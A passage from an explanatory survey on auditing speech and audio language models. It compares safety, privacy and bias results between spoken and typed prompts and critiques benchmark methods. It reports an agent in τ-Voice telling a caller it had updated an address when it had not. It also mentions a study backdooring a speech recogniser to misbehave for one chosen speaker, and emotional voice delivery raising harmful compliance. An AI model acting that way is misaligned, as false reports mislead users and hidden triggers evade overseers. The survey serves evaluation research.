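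To measure recognition separately from response, the team played the same recordings and asked only whether the voice was a child's or an adult's. Gemini-3-Pro answered correctly 83 percent of the time. If it recognises voices equally well while handling a request, failure to recognise the child accounts for at most about 17 of the 45.5 points. The mismatch was greater in Qwen3-Omni, which recognised 90 percent of the children but adapted its answer for 0.5 percent.

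Kimi-Audio recognised only 1.3 percent of the recordings of children. Guessing between two answers would give about 50 percent, so it must have replied "adult" almost regardless of the voice. A model that almost always replied "child" would score close to 100 percent on these recordings, even if it couldn't tell children from adults. The high scores would therefore be more convincing if the test also included matched recordings of adults.

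Two other privacy tests in this tier use recordings of real people. In one, a speaker shares a secret, and later either the same person or somebody else asks for it. Gemini-3-Pro did best, but even in English it revealed the secret to the wrong person about 36 percent of the time. Most of the open models were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The other test uses questions that require a model to infer things like income or health from a voice. GPT-4o-Audio refused 45 percent of these questions, Kimi-Audio 17 percent and every other model less than 5 percent. GPT-4o-Audio's higher rate fits the special training that OpenAI describes for GPT-4o, and a typed test could not have revealed the difference.

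### Leaving misunderstood prompts out of the score

*VoxSafeBench* limits mishearing by discarding unclear clips. In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) instead check whether the model understood each prompt before they score its safety. They gave two open models (Phi-4-multimodal and Qwen2-Audio) 1,400 unsafe prompts in 14 categories, each as text and as speech in one synthetic American voice.

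A judge model first decided whether the reply showed that the model had understood the prompt. If not, the researchers left it out. The judge then labelled each remaining reply as a refusal, a harmless reply that wasn't a refusal, a risky reply with warnings, or a harmful reply. The harmful-answer rate among understood prompts is

$$\frac{\text{understood prompts with a risky or harmful reply}}{\text{all understood prompts}}$$

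Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10 of 100 spoken prompts and misunderstands 20 of the others. Its raw rate of harmful answers is 10 percent. The corrected rate leaves out the 20 misunderstood prompts, so it is 10 out of 80, or 12.5 percent.

| Replies to understood spoken prompts | Phi-4 | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 50.0% | 46.2% |
| Harmless, not a refusal | 39.6% | 41.9% |
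| Risky or harmful | 9.9% | 11.4% |

The refusal rates are far lower than those in *VoxSafeBench*, but much of the difference arises because *VoxSafeBench* counts a safe redirection as a refusal. The first two rows add up to about 90 percent for Phi-4 and 88 percent for Qwen2-Audio, which is within the range of the *VoxSafeBench* results.

Aloufi and colleagues compare speech with text using a score called cross-modal safety inconsistency, which they define as the relative loss of safety when the input changes from text to audio. The score is about 22 percent for Phi-4 and 31 percent for Qwen2-Audio. The paper gives no formula, and the size of the gap depends on which rate the percentage describes. If Qwen2-Audio's harmful-answer rate rose by 31 percent to 11.4 percent, the text rate was about 8.7 percent and the gap is under 3 points. If its refusal rate fell by 31 percent to 46.2 percent,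 the text rate was about 67 percent and the gap is about 21 points. An auditor should therefore report both the text and speech rates along with any ratio.

A second measure is the toxicity of the unsafe replies. Phi-4's were somewhat more toxic when the prompt was spoken, while Qwen2-Audio's were somewhat more toxic when it was typed. Speech therefore made Qwen2-Audio less safe by the first measure but slightly less toxic by the second. This is possible because the toxicity classifier scores how offensive the wording is, not how useful the reply would be to a criminal. Qwen2-Audio gave risky or harmful replies to 21 percent of spoken prompts about drugs, and those replies had an average toxicity of 0.2 on a scale of 100. For hate speech, it gave such replies to 12 percent of spoken prompts, and their average toxicity was 26.9.

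The correction for misunderstanding has two weaknesses. The judge infers understanding from the reply, but "I can't help with that" would suit almost any harmful prompt, so a model that refuses by default could pass the check even if it understood none of the speech. The correction can also make the comparison uneven. If a model understands every typed prompt but only 80 percent of the spoken ones, its two scores cover different sets of prompts, and the misheard prompts may be the ones with the rarest and most dangerous words. Restricting both scores to prompts the model understood in both forms would avoid this.

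The labels are also noisy. One of the researchers labelled 150 replies without seeing the judge's answers, and agreed with the judge 96 percent of the time on understanding but only 68 percent of the time on safety, so a 1.5-point difference between two models' harmful-answer rates means little.

### Why the gap changes direction

Speech makes models look safer in some of these tests and less safe in others. Mishearing can produce the wrong sign by itself. Let $c$ be the share of spoken prompts that a model understands and $h$ its harmful-answer rate on those. If misheard prompts never lead to harmful answers, the rate that a tester observes is

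$$c\times h$$

A model might give harmful answers to 10 percent of typed prompts and 12 percent of the spoken prompts it understands. If it understands three quarters of all spoken prompts and gives no harmful answers to the rest, the observed rate for speech is 9 percent. Speech then appears safer than text, although the model is less safe on the spoken prompts it understands than on typed ones.

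A model can seem safe because it fails to follow the audio, as Kimi-Audio's results in *VoxSafeBench* illustrate. When a child was audible in the background, Kimi-Audio gave a direct answer to 33 percent of requests, against 51 percent for Gemini-3-Pro, which makes it look safer. But it acknowledged the child in only 1.5 percent of its replies, against 42.5 percent for Gemini-3-Pro. The judge classed the other two thirds of Kimi-Audio's replies as broken, off-topic or too generic to show that it had noticed the child. Testing ordinary questions alongside harmful ones exposes this false safety, because a model that can't follow the audio will fail the ordinary questions too.

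Overall scores for text and speech give only a range for how many individual prompts a model handles differently in the two forms. Gemini-3-Pro failed to refuse 17.5 percent of typed English requests and 7.9 percent of spoken ones. If it also failed to refuse all of the latter when they were typed, the two forms disagree on 9.6 percent of requests, all of which the model refused only when spoken. If the two sets of failures don't overlap, the forms disagree on 25.4 percent, including 7.9 percent that the model refused only when typed. GPT-4o's nearly equal over-refusal scores, 0.81 and 0.82, are consistent with disagreement on 1 to 37 percent of prompts, assuming that OpenAI used the same prompts in both forms.

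Some of the reversals are probably real and come from training. Gemini-3-Pro refuses more harmful requests in English speech than in text but protects credentials much less, so speech doesn't affect all its safeguards in the same way. The weaker protection of credentials may come from training on transcription and dictation, which could teach a model to repeat whatever it hears, but nobody has tested this. For Phi-4 and Qwen2-Audio, Aloufi and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the components that connect the audio encoder to the language model. That is still a guess, because it rests on only two models, which also differ in their language models and training data.

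Speech can have opposite effects on two versions of the same model. The standard version of Qwen3-Omni gave fair answers to 36 percent of the English competence questions with typed labels, and half that share with speech. The thinking version gave fair answers to 11 percent with typed labels, and speech doubled that share.

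## Behaviour that depends on the voice

A matched pair compares a typed prompt with one recording of it, but people can say the same words in many ways. Suppose a model refuses a request from a calm speaker and grants the same request from an angry one. Both recordings have the same transcript, so a text test has a single prompt for the two of them, and its single result must be wrong about one. Rates work the same way. If a model gives harmful answers to a share $p_1$ of requests in one voice, $p_2$ in another and $q$ when they are typed, then

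$$\max\big(|q-p_1|,\,|q-p_2|\big)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,|p_1-p_2|$$

With results of 4 percent for calm voices and 24 percent for angry ones, any text result will differ from at least one of them by 10 percentage points or more.

Aligning the shared space more closely doesn't make the text test adequate. Perfect alignment would give both deliveries the same answer, but only by discarding information about the voice, which sentence encoders are trained to do. Speech LLMs vary in how much the voice affects them. *VoiceBBQ* (2025), a test of social bias, found that the speaker's gender and accent hardly affected Qwen2-Audio's scores but did affect LLaMA-Omni's.

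Someone can also create such a dependence on purpose. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) shows that tampering with a speech recogniser during training can make it misbehave for only one chosen speaker, without the transcript revealing that the voice was the cause.

### Harmful requests in six emotions

In *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a speaker's emotion changes how often models comply with harmful requests. They had a TTS system read the 520 requests in AdvBench in a neutral voice and in five emotions (angry, disgusted, fearful, happy and sad), each at low, medium and high intensity. This gave 8,320 recordings, with the words and the speaker's characteristics held fixed. The team remade any emotional clip unless at least three annotators agreed on its emotion and intensity.

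The team used two measures of harm. The non-refusal rate is the share of replies that contain no stock refusal phrase, such as "I am sorry". The unsafe rate is the share of replies that GPT-4o, used as a judge, labelled both compliant and harmful. In the table below, the speech columns show averages over the six emotions, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | Non-refusal, text | Non-refusal, speech | Unsafe, text | Unsafe, speech | Unsafe, lowest and highest emotion |
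|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 1.0 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 angry, 2.8 sad |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 angry, 0.4 sad |
| DeSTA2.5 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 neutral and angry, 1.0 fearful |
| SALMONN 7B | 19.8 | 87.0 | 23.7 | 28.1 | 21.7 fearful, 34.2 neutral |
| SALMONN 13B | 30.4 | 75.2 | 48.5 | 73.6 | 70.8 angry, 81.0 disgusted |
| Typhoon-audio | 56.4 | 79.6 | 45.2 | 68.2 | 64.0 neutral, 71.8 angry |
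| SpeechGPT | 8.9 | 29.6 | 19.0 | 15.1 | 12.8 angry, 17.5 neutral |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 1.2 | 10.1 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 3.1 sad, 8.0 angry |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.9 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 1.7 neutral, 3.1 disgusted and happy |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.9 | 9.9 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 2.8 angry, 4.8 disgusted |

SALMONN 7B's non-refusal rate more than quadrupled, from 19.81% to 86.95%. The paper gives this rise as 67.14%, but the unit should be percentage points. The model's unsafe rate rose by only 4.5 points, so most of the extra non-refusals weren't harmful answers. The phrase list counts garbled or irrelevant replies as compliance because they contain no apology. It also counts some harmful replies as refusals. On typed requests, the judge found more unsafe replies from SALMONN 7B than there were replies without a refusal phrase, so some replies must have apologised and then given harmful content.

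Speech has a higher non-refusal rate than text in nine of the ten models, but a higher unsafe rate in only six. The claim that speech makes models less safe therefore holds much better for non-refusal, the cruder measure.

The most dangerous emotion varies by model. Anger gives MiniCPM-o its highest unsafe rate and SpeechGPT its lowest, while a neutral voice is worst for SALMONN 7B. Feng and colleagues conclude that medium intensity often carries the most risk. They tested each model's worst non-neutral emotion at three intensities, and the unsafe rate was highest at medium intensity in five of the ten models, at high intensity in two and at low intensity in two. Qwen2.5-Omni showed no difference. MiniCPM-o's unsafe rate for angry speech was 3.5 percent at low intensity, 3.7 percent at medium and 16.9 percent at high, compared with 1.2 percent for text, so an auditor who tested only mild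 anger would have missed most of the increase.

The smaller differences between emotions are harder to interpret, because the study has only one neutral recording of each request. Two neutral readings of the same request might have produced different answers, as two playback speeds did in Hsu and colleagues' experiment with puzzles. Emotion could also make some words harder to recognise, and neither measure checks whether the model understood the request.

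### Advice that changes with the speaker

A speaker's apparent gender, age or accent can also change what a model says about harmless matters. In Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, the evidence comes from 1,370 recordings, some real and some synthetic, which pair a man and a woman saying the same words. The team matched each pair for accent, age range and length. Eight models then had to choose which of two terms described the speaker, for example "lawyer" or "legal assistant". The measure is a log odds ratio:

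$$\text{LOR}=\ln\frac{N(\text{man, male term})\times N(\text{woman, female term})}{N(\text{woman, male term})\times N(\text{man, female term})}$$

Here $N$ counts choices, and "male term" means the term that fits the stereotype of men. A score of 0 means that the voice made no difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.63 for professions. If it followed the stereotype equally often for men and women, it did so in 58 percent of choices, compared with 50 percent for a score of 0. It scored 0.23, or about 53 percent, in a text version that put a typical man's or woman's name before the same words, because a bare transcript could not have shown any difference. These scores show that a voice had more influence than a name. They do not establish the broader claim that speech amplifies bias, because the comparison depends on how strongly the names signal gender.

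In its other experiment, the team changed only the pitch, lowering the highest-pitched eighth of the recordings to the pitch of the lowest-pitched eighth. Gemini 2.5 Pro then chose stereotypically female adjectives for 47.1 percent of the altered recordings, almost the same as the 46.6 percent for naturally low voices. Pitch therefore affects the choice, possibly through apparent gender, since the models also classified fewer of the lowered voices as female.

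Few users ask a model to pick an adjective for them, and a forced choice can exaggerate bias. *VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) used open-ended tasks and recordings of 91 actors saying the same sentences. It compared the content of replies to men and women by taking the percentage of each group that received each kind of reply, adding up the absolute differences and halving the total. If a model suggested cooking to 60 percent of women and 20 percent of men, and hiking to everyone else, the score would be 40. Averaged over 12 models, the score was 14.0 for suggesting hobbies and 1.9 for reviewing job candidates. DeSTA2.5 scored 45.9 on hobbies, suggesting cooking and yoga more often to women and hiking and martial arts more often to men. On the same scale, the difference in refusals was at most 6.6 for any model or task, so an audit that counted only refusals would have missed the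 largest effects.

A similar shift could matter much more in medicine. *MedVoiceBias* (Tam and Chen, 2025) tested whether models would recommend surgery in 170 clinical cases, each read in 36 cloned voices. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B recommended it for 85.3 percent of cases in young voices and 73.5 percent in old ones. The recordings in old voices were also longer and had more transcription errors (8.9 percent of words against 6.1), so age may not explain the whole difference. When the model had to name a likely disease first, it recommended surgery less often for young voices (23.7 percent) than for old ones (28.2 percent). The same instruction removed the significant differences between men's and women's voices in all six models tested.

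These differences between voices are separate from the gap between speech and text. DeSTA2.5 recommended surgery in 53.9 percent of typed cases and 88.8 percent of spoken ones, a gap of 34.9 points, but its rates for young and old voices were less than 3 points apart.

Evidence on accent is weaker. Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Voice Behind the Words*, cloned voices with six English accents and collected 2,880 replies from three models. On a scale from 1 to 5, a judge model rated the replies' helpfulness at 3.15 for the Eastern European woman's voice and 3.62 for the Southern British woman's. Across all replies, the effect of accent wasn't statistically significant. Eighteen human raters, who chose the best and worst of four replies, found replies to the Eastern European and Chinese accents significantly less helpful than replies to the US accent. But each combination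 of accent and gender was cloned from one speaker, so the differences may come from something else about that person's voice or from the cloning.

### When a model should respond to the voice

Removing every effect of the voice would solve these problems but create others. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) collects 183 scenarios from 14 sectors in which a voice agent has to choose an action. In nearly all of them, the audio changes the right action while the words stay the same. For example, someone with a child's voice places a bet, a medical monitor beeps while a customer agrees to have the electricity cut off, or a caller to a hotel asks for help with bags in a frightened whisper. Most of the expected actions rest on Mangla's interpretation of regulations, guidance or common practice in the sector.

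When the audio warranted a protective action, the 28 systems still carried out the routine request 41 percent of the time. On ordinary calls, they took an unnecessary protective action 12 percent of the time. A cascade, which never received the sound, had corresponding rates of 58 and 15 percent. Failure to hear the cue explains only some of the errors. The four leading systems all identified the medical monitor when asked what was audible, but three of them still scheduled the disconnection. When these four recognised the caller's state, they still took the routine action in 52 percent of cases involving quieter states, such as confusion, resignation or sarcasm, compared with 6 percent of cases involving acute alarm, such as panic or gasping.

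Stating the rule in the scenario seems to help, since only then did the leading systems improve on the cascade on emotional calls. This matters for an audit because a failure under a stated rule is a failure to follow instructions, while a failure without one may partly reflect the benchmark designers' opinion of what the caller needed. Almost all the emotional recordings also use the same synthetic voice.

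Training can make a model more responsive to the voice, but it could also teach it to be cautious with everybody. In *ParaBridge*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained the thinking version of Qwen3-Omni to answer as it would if a written reminder told it to consider the voice and background. Its average over six voice-dependent tasks rose from 14.6 to 40.3 percent, but the share of *VoxSafeBench* cases in which it adapted its answer to a child's voice rose only from 6.1 to 18.4 percent. To check for excessive caution, they kept the words and replaced the cue with a harmless one, such as an adult's voice. The trained model gave false alarms in 3.4 percent of these cases, compared with 6.1 percent for the original model with the reminder.

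Almost none of this change was visible in the model's representations. CKA between the original and trained models stayed above 0.998 through the first 46 of 48 layers and fell to 0.907 at the last layer. An auditor who compared only the middle layers would have missed the change.

### Which differences count as failures

An auditor can't tell from the size of a difference whether it is a failure. Each task needs its own standard, preferably written before anyone sees the results, which has to come from the developer's policy, the law or the user's request.

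| Words that stay fixed | What changes in the recording | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A request for weapon instructions | Calm or angry voice | Refuse both |
| A candidate's interview answer | Accent | Give both the same assessment |
| A request to place a bet | Adult's or child's voice | Take the adult's bet, but check the child's age first |
| A request for hobby ideas | Man's or woman's voice | Give similar ideas, unless the user asks for tailored ones |

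The last row follows *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026), which treats tailoring to age or gender as appropriate only when the user explicitly requests it. The rule suits matters of taste but would work poorly for safety, since a child placing a bet won't ask for an age check. It also makes some bias results debatable. For example, the hobby task in *VIBE* asked what the speaker might enjoy, which a model could take as an invitation to use the voice.

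In a survey of 1,000 US adults by Holtermann and colleagues, 43.6 percent said they would avoid voice systems that inferred attributes such as gender or ethnicity to shape replies. Developers may also forbid such inferences, as OpenAI did for some traits in GPT-4o. Because a voice is uncertain evidence of age, a mild response such as checking the caller's age is easier to justify than a refusal, which would wrongly turn away adults who sound young.

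Where behaviour should stay the same across voices, the auditor needs to distinguish a consistent preference for one group from random variation. In *Evaluating Bias in Spoken Dialogue LLMs for Real-World Decisions and Recommendations*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) took the absolute difference between two groups of voices in the chance of a favourable decision for each case, then averaged across cases. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 0.20 for young against elderly voices and 0.05 for accent. Because the measure ignores direction, decisions that flip at random raise it as much as decisions that always favour the young. Comparing two young voices would show how much of the 0.20 is ordinary variation. A signed score, such as *VoxSafeBench*'s net bias score, would then show which group the remaining difference favours.

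When the right action depends on the speaker's voice, the test has to include both voices. An agent that checks everyone's age handles every child correctly and every adult wrongly, while one that ignores the voice does the opposite, so each gets half of the recordings right. Mangla therefore adds a stricter score, which counts a scenario as handled only if the agent acts correctly on both recordings. Both agents score zero on this measure. An agent tested on text alone also scores zero, because the two recordings share a transcript and so lead to the same action. The best system handled 35 percent of the 130 scenarios in which the two voices call for different actions.

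Equal treatment can also mean that a model doesn't detect the difference between voices. Ambilduke and colleagues asked models to choose between a continuation that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it, so choosing each 50 percent of the time is balanced. They tested elderly voices alone and then with the speaker's age added in writing.

| Model | Elderly voices recognised | Stereotyped choices, voice only | Stereotyped choices, age also written |
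|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 88.1% | 53.1% | 85.3% |
| MOSS-Audio | 96.3% | 60.4% | 78.7% |
| Voxtral | 13.4% | 48.8% | 75.7% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0% | 44.3% | 54.2% |

Voxtral looks fair when it has only the voice, but it rarely recognises elderly speakers, and it follows the stereotype once it is given their age. Qwen3-Omni usually recognises elderly speakers, and its responses still stay balanced until the prompt mentions age. Either model could become biased in a product that passes it the caller's age from an account record. An audit that finds balanced results therefore also needs to test whether the model recognises the attribute from the voice, and to repeat the original test with the attribute written out.

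### Failures in the spoken reply

The experiments above scored words, choices or actions, but a reply with acceptable words can still sound wrong. A model might answer a grieving caller cheerfully, sound impatient with one accent or slip into the user's voice, as GPT-4o occasionally did. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues found that 88 percent of comparisons between accents ended in a tie on respectfulness, but their judge read the replies as text, so it couldn't detect a condescending tone. Wu and colleagues tested models that speak but transcribed the speech before scoring it, so their results also exclude tone.

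Checking the output voice can miss errors in the words, too. Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Voice or Stereotype?*, found no sign that stereotypes in the content changed the apparent gender of the output voice. Most such models use one fixed voice, so little could change. But when the models had to state the speaker's gender, they relied on the speaker's words instead of the voice. The worst model misidentified 90 percent of speakers whose words clashed with the stereotype for their voice and 2 percent of those whose words matched it.

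Tone is difficult to check automatically. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) found that audio models acting as judges can tell suitable from unsuitable alternatives when they receive both, but fail when they score one at a time, which is the usual procedure. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept the words of spoken dialogues fixed and found that changing the delivery affected different audio models' safety judgements in different ways. Until such judges improve, an auditor needs people to listen to a sample of the replies, preferably in pairs where each reply answers the same words spoken by a different person.

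## Synthetic speech, real recordings and scoring by transcript

In most speech tests, testers take prompts from a text test, have a text-to-speech system read them aloud, play the recordings to the model, transcribe its replies and give the transcripts to a judge model. OpenAI's 2024 tests of GPT-4o largely followed this pattern. Each step can distort the result, with some distortions making the model look worse than it is and others making it look better.

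### From a typed prompt to a score

A tester who converts a text test to speech first has to decide whether prompts such as "Can I take 2 x 1.5 mg tonight? Answer in a table." belong in the spoken version. *MiMo-Audio* (2025), the technical report on the model of the same name, describes how its developers converted MultiChallenge, a text test of multi-turn conversations, to speech. They removed conversations with too many mathematical symbols, tables, web addresses or other things that people don't say aloud. This is reasonable, but the spoken test then covers less than the text test, so the two scores are comparable only if the tester recomputes the text score on the remaining prompts. In a safety test, the removed prompts could be the ones with code or chemical formulas.

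If the tester keeps the prompt, someone has to write out the symbols as words. Otherwise the TTS system might read them as "two ex one point five em gee", the kind of misreading that OpenAI warned about in its GPT-4o tests.

The synthetic voice then reads the sentence fluently, usually as an adult, while real callers include people whose speech is much harder to recognise. *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026) tested speech recognisers on real and synthetic children's speech. A recogniser trained on synthetic speech got 2.1 percent of words wrong in the synthetic test and 16.4 percent in the real one. This is partly because the synthetic test resembled the training data. But a recogniser trained only on real children's speech also did better on the synthetic test, getting 4.4 percent of words wrong compared with 8.8 percent in the real one.

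The recording is also cleaner than a call from a busy kitchen, so a good score is weak evidence that the system can handle noise. Synthetic speech can also make a system look worse than it is. *Synthetic Twins* (2026), a study of Turkish speech recognition, cites earlier work in which synthetic speech caused false alarms, meaning failures that don't occur with human speech, in 21 to 34 percent of cases. To find which properties synthetic speech lacks, the study makes each synthetic clip more like a matching real recording in pitch, speaker identity, recording channel and timing.

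Suppose the model replies, "No more than fifteen milligrams a day." If the recogniser writes "fifty", the judge will be grading dangerous advice that the model never gave. Mishearing "fifty" as "fifteen" could hide dangerous advice. The Mimo-Audio team accepted this risk when they transcribed replies with Whisper and had GPT-4o-mini grade the text. Other testers grade the text that many voice models generate alongside their speech. That avoids transcription errors, but nobody checks whether the speech matches the text.

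Scoring by transcript leaves out tone, which audio models also judge unreliably. *ParaS2S* (2025) found that they rely heavily on the words to guess a plausible context, and often neglect or invent vocal cues. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), models' judgements of tone and background sound from raw audio barely correlated with people's. The correlations were as low as 0.10 for GPT-4o Realtime and 0.04 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.88 for background sound and 0.89 for tone when it read transcripts with notes such as "laughs" added. Models therefore seem to have more trouble hearing the cues than judging them, but using transcripts this way requires someone to write accurate notes.

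Listeners can separate failures that a transcript mixes together or leaves out. In *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026), users compared two spoken replies to their own question and marked why they disliked the losing one. About half of the complaints about GPT Realtime 1.5 were that it had misheard the user. Nearly all of the complaints about Qwen3-Omni were about problems with the speech it produced, which a transcript-based score would have missed.

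### Tests that models can pass without listening

One question in the audio benchmark MMAU asks the model to identify the source of a "moo sound" in a recording. Any text model can answer "cow" without the recording. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (Foo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines how common such questions are by testing eight speech LLMs on three benchmarks with and without the recordings. For the tests without recordings, the researchers left out the audio instead of playing silence, because silence can itself change a model's answers. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

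| Benchmark | With audio | Without audio | Share of score kept | Share kept above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 68.6 | 44.6 | 65% | 45% |
| MMAR | 56.5 | 34.2 | 61% | 29% |
| MMAU-Pro (multiple choice) | 50.0 | 36.0 | 72% | 42% |

The paper's headline is that models keep 60 to 72 percent of their scores without audio. This overstates the problem, because guessing alone gives about 25 percent. If $F$ is accuracy with audio, $N$ accuracy without it and $g$ the accuracy of guessing, the share of real performance that survives is

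$$\frac{N-g}{F-g}$$

which gives the last column. A loss of more than half is better news than the headline, but 29 to 45 percent is still a lot for tests of hearing.

If a model can answer an item from the typed question alone, swapping the recording for any other would not change the answer, so the item tests only text ability. Such items can badly mislead an auditor, because a model that can barely process audio would score about as well as it does on text, and the behaviour gap would look small.

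How much a benchmark score depends on the audio also varies by model. On MMAU, Audio Flamingo 3 scores higher than DeSTA2.5 but gains less from the recordings. Its score rises 14 points, from 60.9 percent without audio to 75.0 with it, while DeSTA2.5 rises 37 points, from 28.1 percent, which is close to guessing, to 65.2. Without audio, Audio Flamingo 3 also scores 15 points higher than the text model it was built from, so it may have learned from its audio training what answers such questions tend to have.

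Questions about speech depend on the recording more than most other questions do. Across the three benchmarks, removing the recording lowered scores by 25 to 28 points on speech questions, but by only 3 points on MMAU-Pro's questions about everyday sounds.

Foo and colleagues also report that, of the items that need audio at all, only 3.0 to 4.2 percent need the complete clip. Items that need audio make up 22 to 30 percent of the total, so about 1 percent of all items need the complete clip. Some of the other 99 percent still require listening to part of it. The team cut each clip into two to five equal parts and played each part alone. If the model answered correctly from any part, they counted the item as not needing the whole clip. Lucky guesses also lower the figure, because a model that guesses separately on five parts, with four options each time, has a $1-0.75^5$ or 76 percent chance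 of being right at least once.

In a matched pair, the spoken version contains the whole prompt, so a model can't answer from a typed question without using the audio. It can still use only the words, which matters if the test is about the voice. Mangla therefore gives the same system the exact transcript as text and subtracts that score from its audio score. Running a cascade on the same two tests shows how much of the difference could come from transcription errors alone.

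### Typed text that overrides the sound

Many spoken tests include typed material, such as instructions, answer choices or earlier turns. One version of the converted MultiChallenge, for example, presents the conversation history as text. If models give more weight to typed text than to sound, the typed material can determine the result even when the recording contains the answer.

In *When Audio and Text Disagree*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) added a typed description to each recording. The prompt included a warning that the description might be accurate, inaccurate or irrelevant. When the description contradicted the recording, Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on questions about sounds fell from 87.5 to 1.5 percent. Six of the seven models fell to 0.1 percent or less on recognising emotion in speech. Audio Flamingo 2 was misled least, scoring 35.3 percent on sounds and 15.9 percent on emotion.

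Telling Qwen2-Audio to prioritize the audio raised its accuracy on sounds to only 1.8 percent. Fine-tuning on 1,000 conflicting examples raised it to 42.1 percent, but lowered accuracy with true descriptions from 100 to 90.9 percent. Fine-tuning helped little on classifying noises such as coughs, a task outside the training data, where accuracy with false descriptions rose from 11.8 to 17.7 percent.

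These were older open models, and newer evidence shows a weaker effect in the same direction. Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, told models to trust the audio and measured how often they followed contradictory text instead. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so 16.6 percent of the time and GPT-4o 23.2 percent. When a transcript replaced the audio, so that both sources were text, the rates fell to 1.6 and 0.9 percent respectively. The words were the same, so the models seem to give words less weight when they are spoken.

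Models can often use the evidence in a recording even when theyFOLLOW conflicting text instead. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Following*, kept the audio fixed and removed only the conflicting text. In 64.1 percent of cases across five models, the preferred answer switched from the one that fitted the text to the one that fitted the audio. If a tester adds a typed hint about the speaker, the score could therefore reflect how the model reads the hint, even if the model would have picked up the cue from the audio alone.

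### Customer-service calls in τ-voice

Short questions with clean audio also leave out most of what happens in a phone call. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turns 278 typed customer-service tasks into simulated calls about shop orders, flights and phone contracts. GPT-4.1 writes the caller's lines, a TTS system speaks them, and the agent can look up and change records. Success depends mainly on whether the database ends up in the right state, which catches failures that a transcript may not show. For example, one agent told the caller it had updated a shipping address when it hadn't.

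In the clean condition, callers have American accents and there is no background noise or interruption. The realistic condition adds varied accents, noise, lost fragments of sound, interruptions and remarks to other people in the room. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Agent | Typed | Clean speech | Realistic speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 85 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 54 | – | – |
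| Google's Gemini Live | – | 31 | 26 |
| OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 | – | 49 | 35 |
| xAI's Grok Voice Agent | – | 51 | 38 |

No agent in the table has both a typed and a spoken score, so the drop from 85 percent isn't a behaviour gap as defined here. GPT-5 is a different model from the voice agents, and it can reason for as long as it needs because no caller is waiting. With GPT-4.1 as the baseline, the gap to xAI's agent in clean speech shrinks from 34 points to 3. In the phone-contract tasks the gap reverses, with xAI's agent completing 58 percent of clean calls and GPT-4.1 only 34 percent of typed conversations. A business can use the comparison to see how much work it would have lost by replacing the best text agent with one of these voice agents, but not how much of that loss comes from speech.

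The drop of 5 to 14 points from clean to realistic speech is better evidence about the effect of sound because the agent is the same in both conditions. It does not measure the effect of telephone compression, which both conditions use.

To separate the causes, Ray and colleagues added one difficulty at a time to the 114 shop tasks. Varied accents lowered the score of xAI's agent by 18 points and Google's by only 1. Interruptions and other turn-taking problems lowered Google's score by 11 points and OpenAI's by 14, while xAI's rose by 4. Small changes like that 4-point gain may be due to chance, because including a second run moved the best and worst clean scores by 3 points each.

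Two people also reviewed 91 failed calls. Forty-three were clean calls on tasks that text models could do but most voice agents couldn't. The agent's first serious mistake was faulty reasoning in 13 of these 43 calls and mishearing in 10. The simulated caller, which is part of the test, caused another 9 failures, about a fifth of the 43. Agents often got a caller's name or email address wrong even when the caller spelled it out, and could then do nothing else on the account.

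Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, an update from the company behind the benchmark, reports that the best voice agent score rose from 30 percent in August 2025 to 67 percent in April 2026. Sierra argues that text and voice scores are directly comparable because the tasks and scoring are identical, but the text and voice agents still differ. A fairer comparison would run the same text model on typed conversations and inside a cascade. Sierra lists cascades as future work.

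On a later version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* gives the voice agent Phonic 1.1 a score of 82.8 percent. GPT-Live-1 scores 74.5 percent when it delegates work to OpenAI's text model Astra, and 59.3 percent with the cheaper Sol at a lower reasoning setting. The same voice model can thus differ by 15 points depending on the text model behind it. (GPT-Live-1 also receives extra instructions about delegation, so its rank among the other agents is less certain.)

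### Audio MultiChallenge and unscripted speech

A program makes the callers in τ-voice hesitate and interrupt. *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings of real people instead. Its 452 English conversations come from 47 speakers and total about 15 hours. Contributors received a plan for the conversation but no script, and the team left in the hesitations, room noise and interruptions. One group of tasks depends on self-corrections that a typist would have edited out before sending, such as "Let's make it four yuccas, hmm no six."

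A model passes a conversation only if its last reply meets every requirement the contributor wrote. The best model in the paper, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed 54.65 percent of conversations. OpenAI has since reported in *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* that GPT-Realtime-2 scores 13.8 percent higher than GPT-Realtime-1.5. These scores are not estimates of how often a model fails in ordinary use, because contributors kept talking until GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro made a mistake, and only then saved the conversation.

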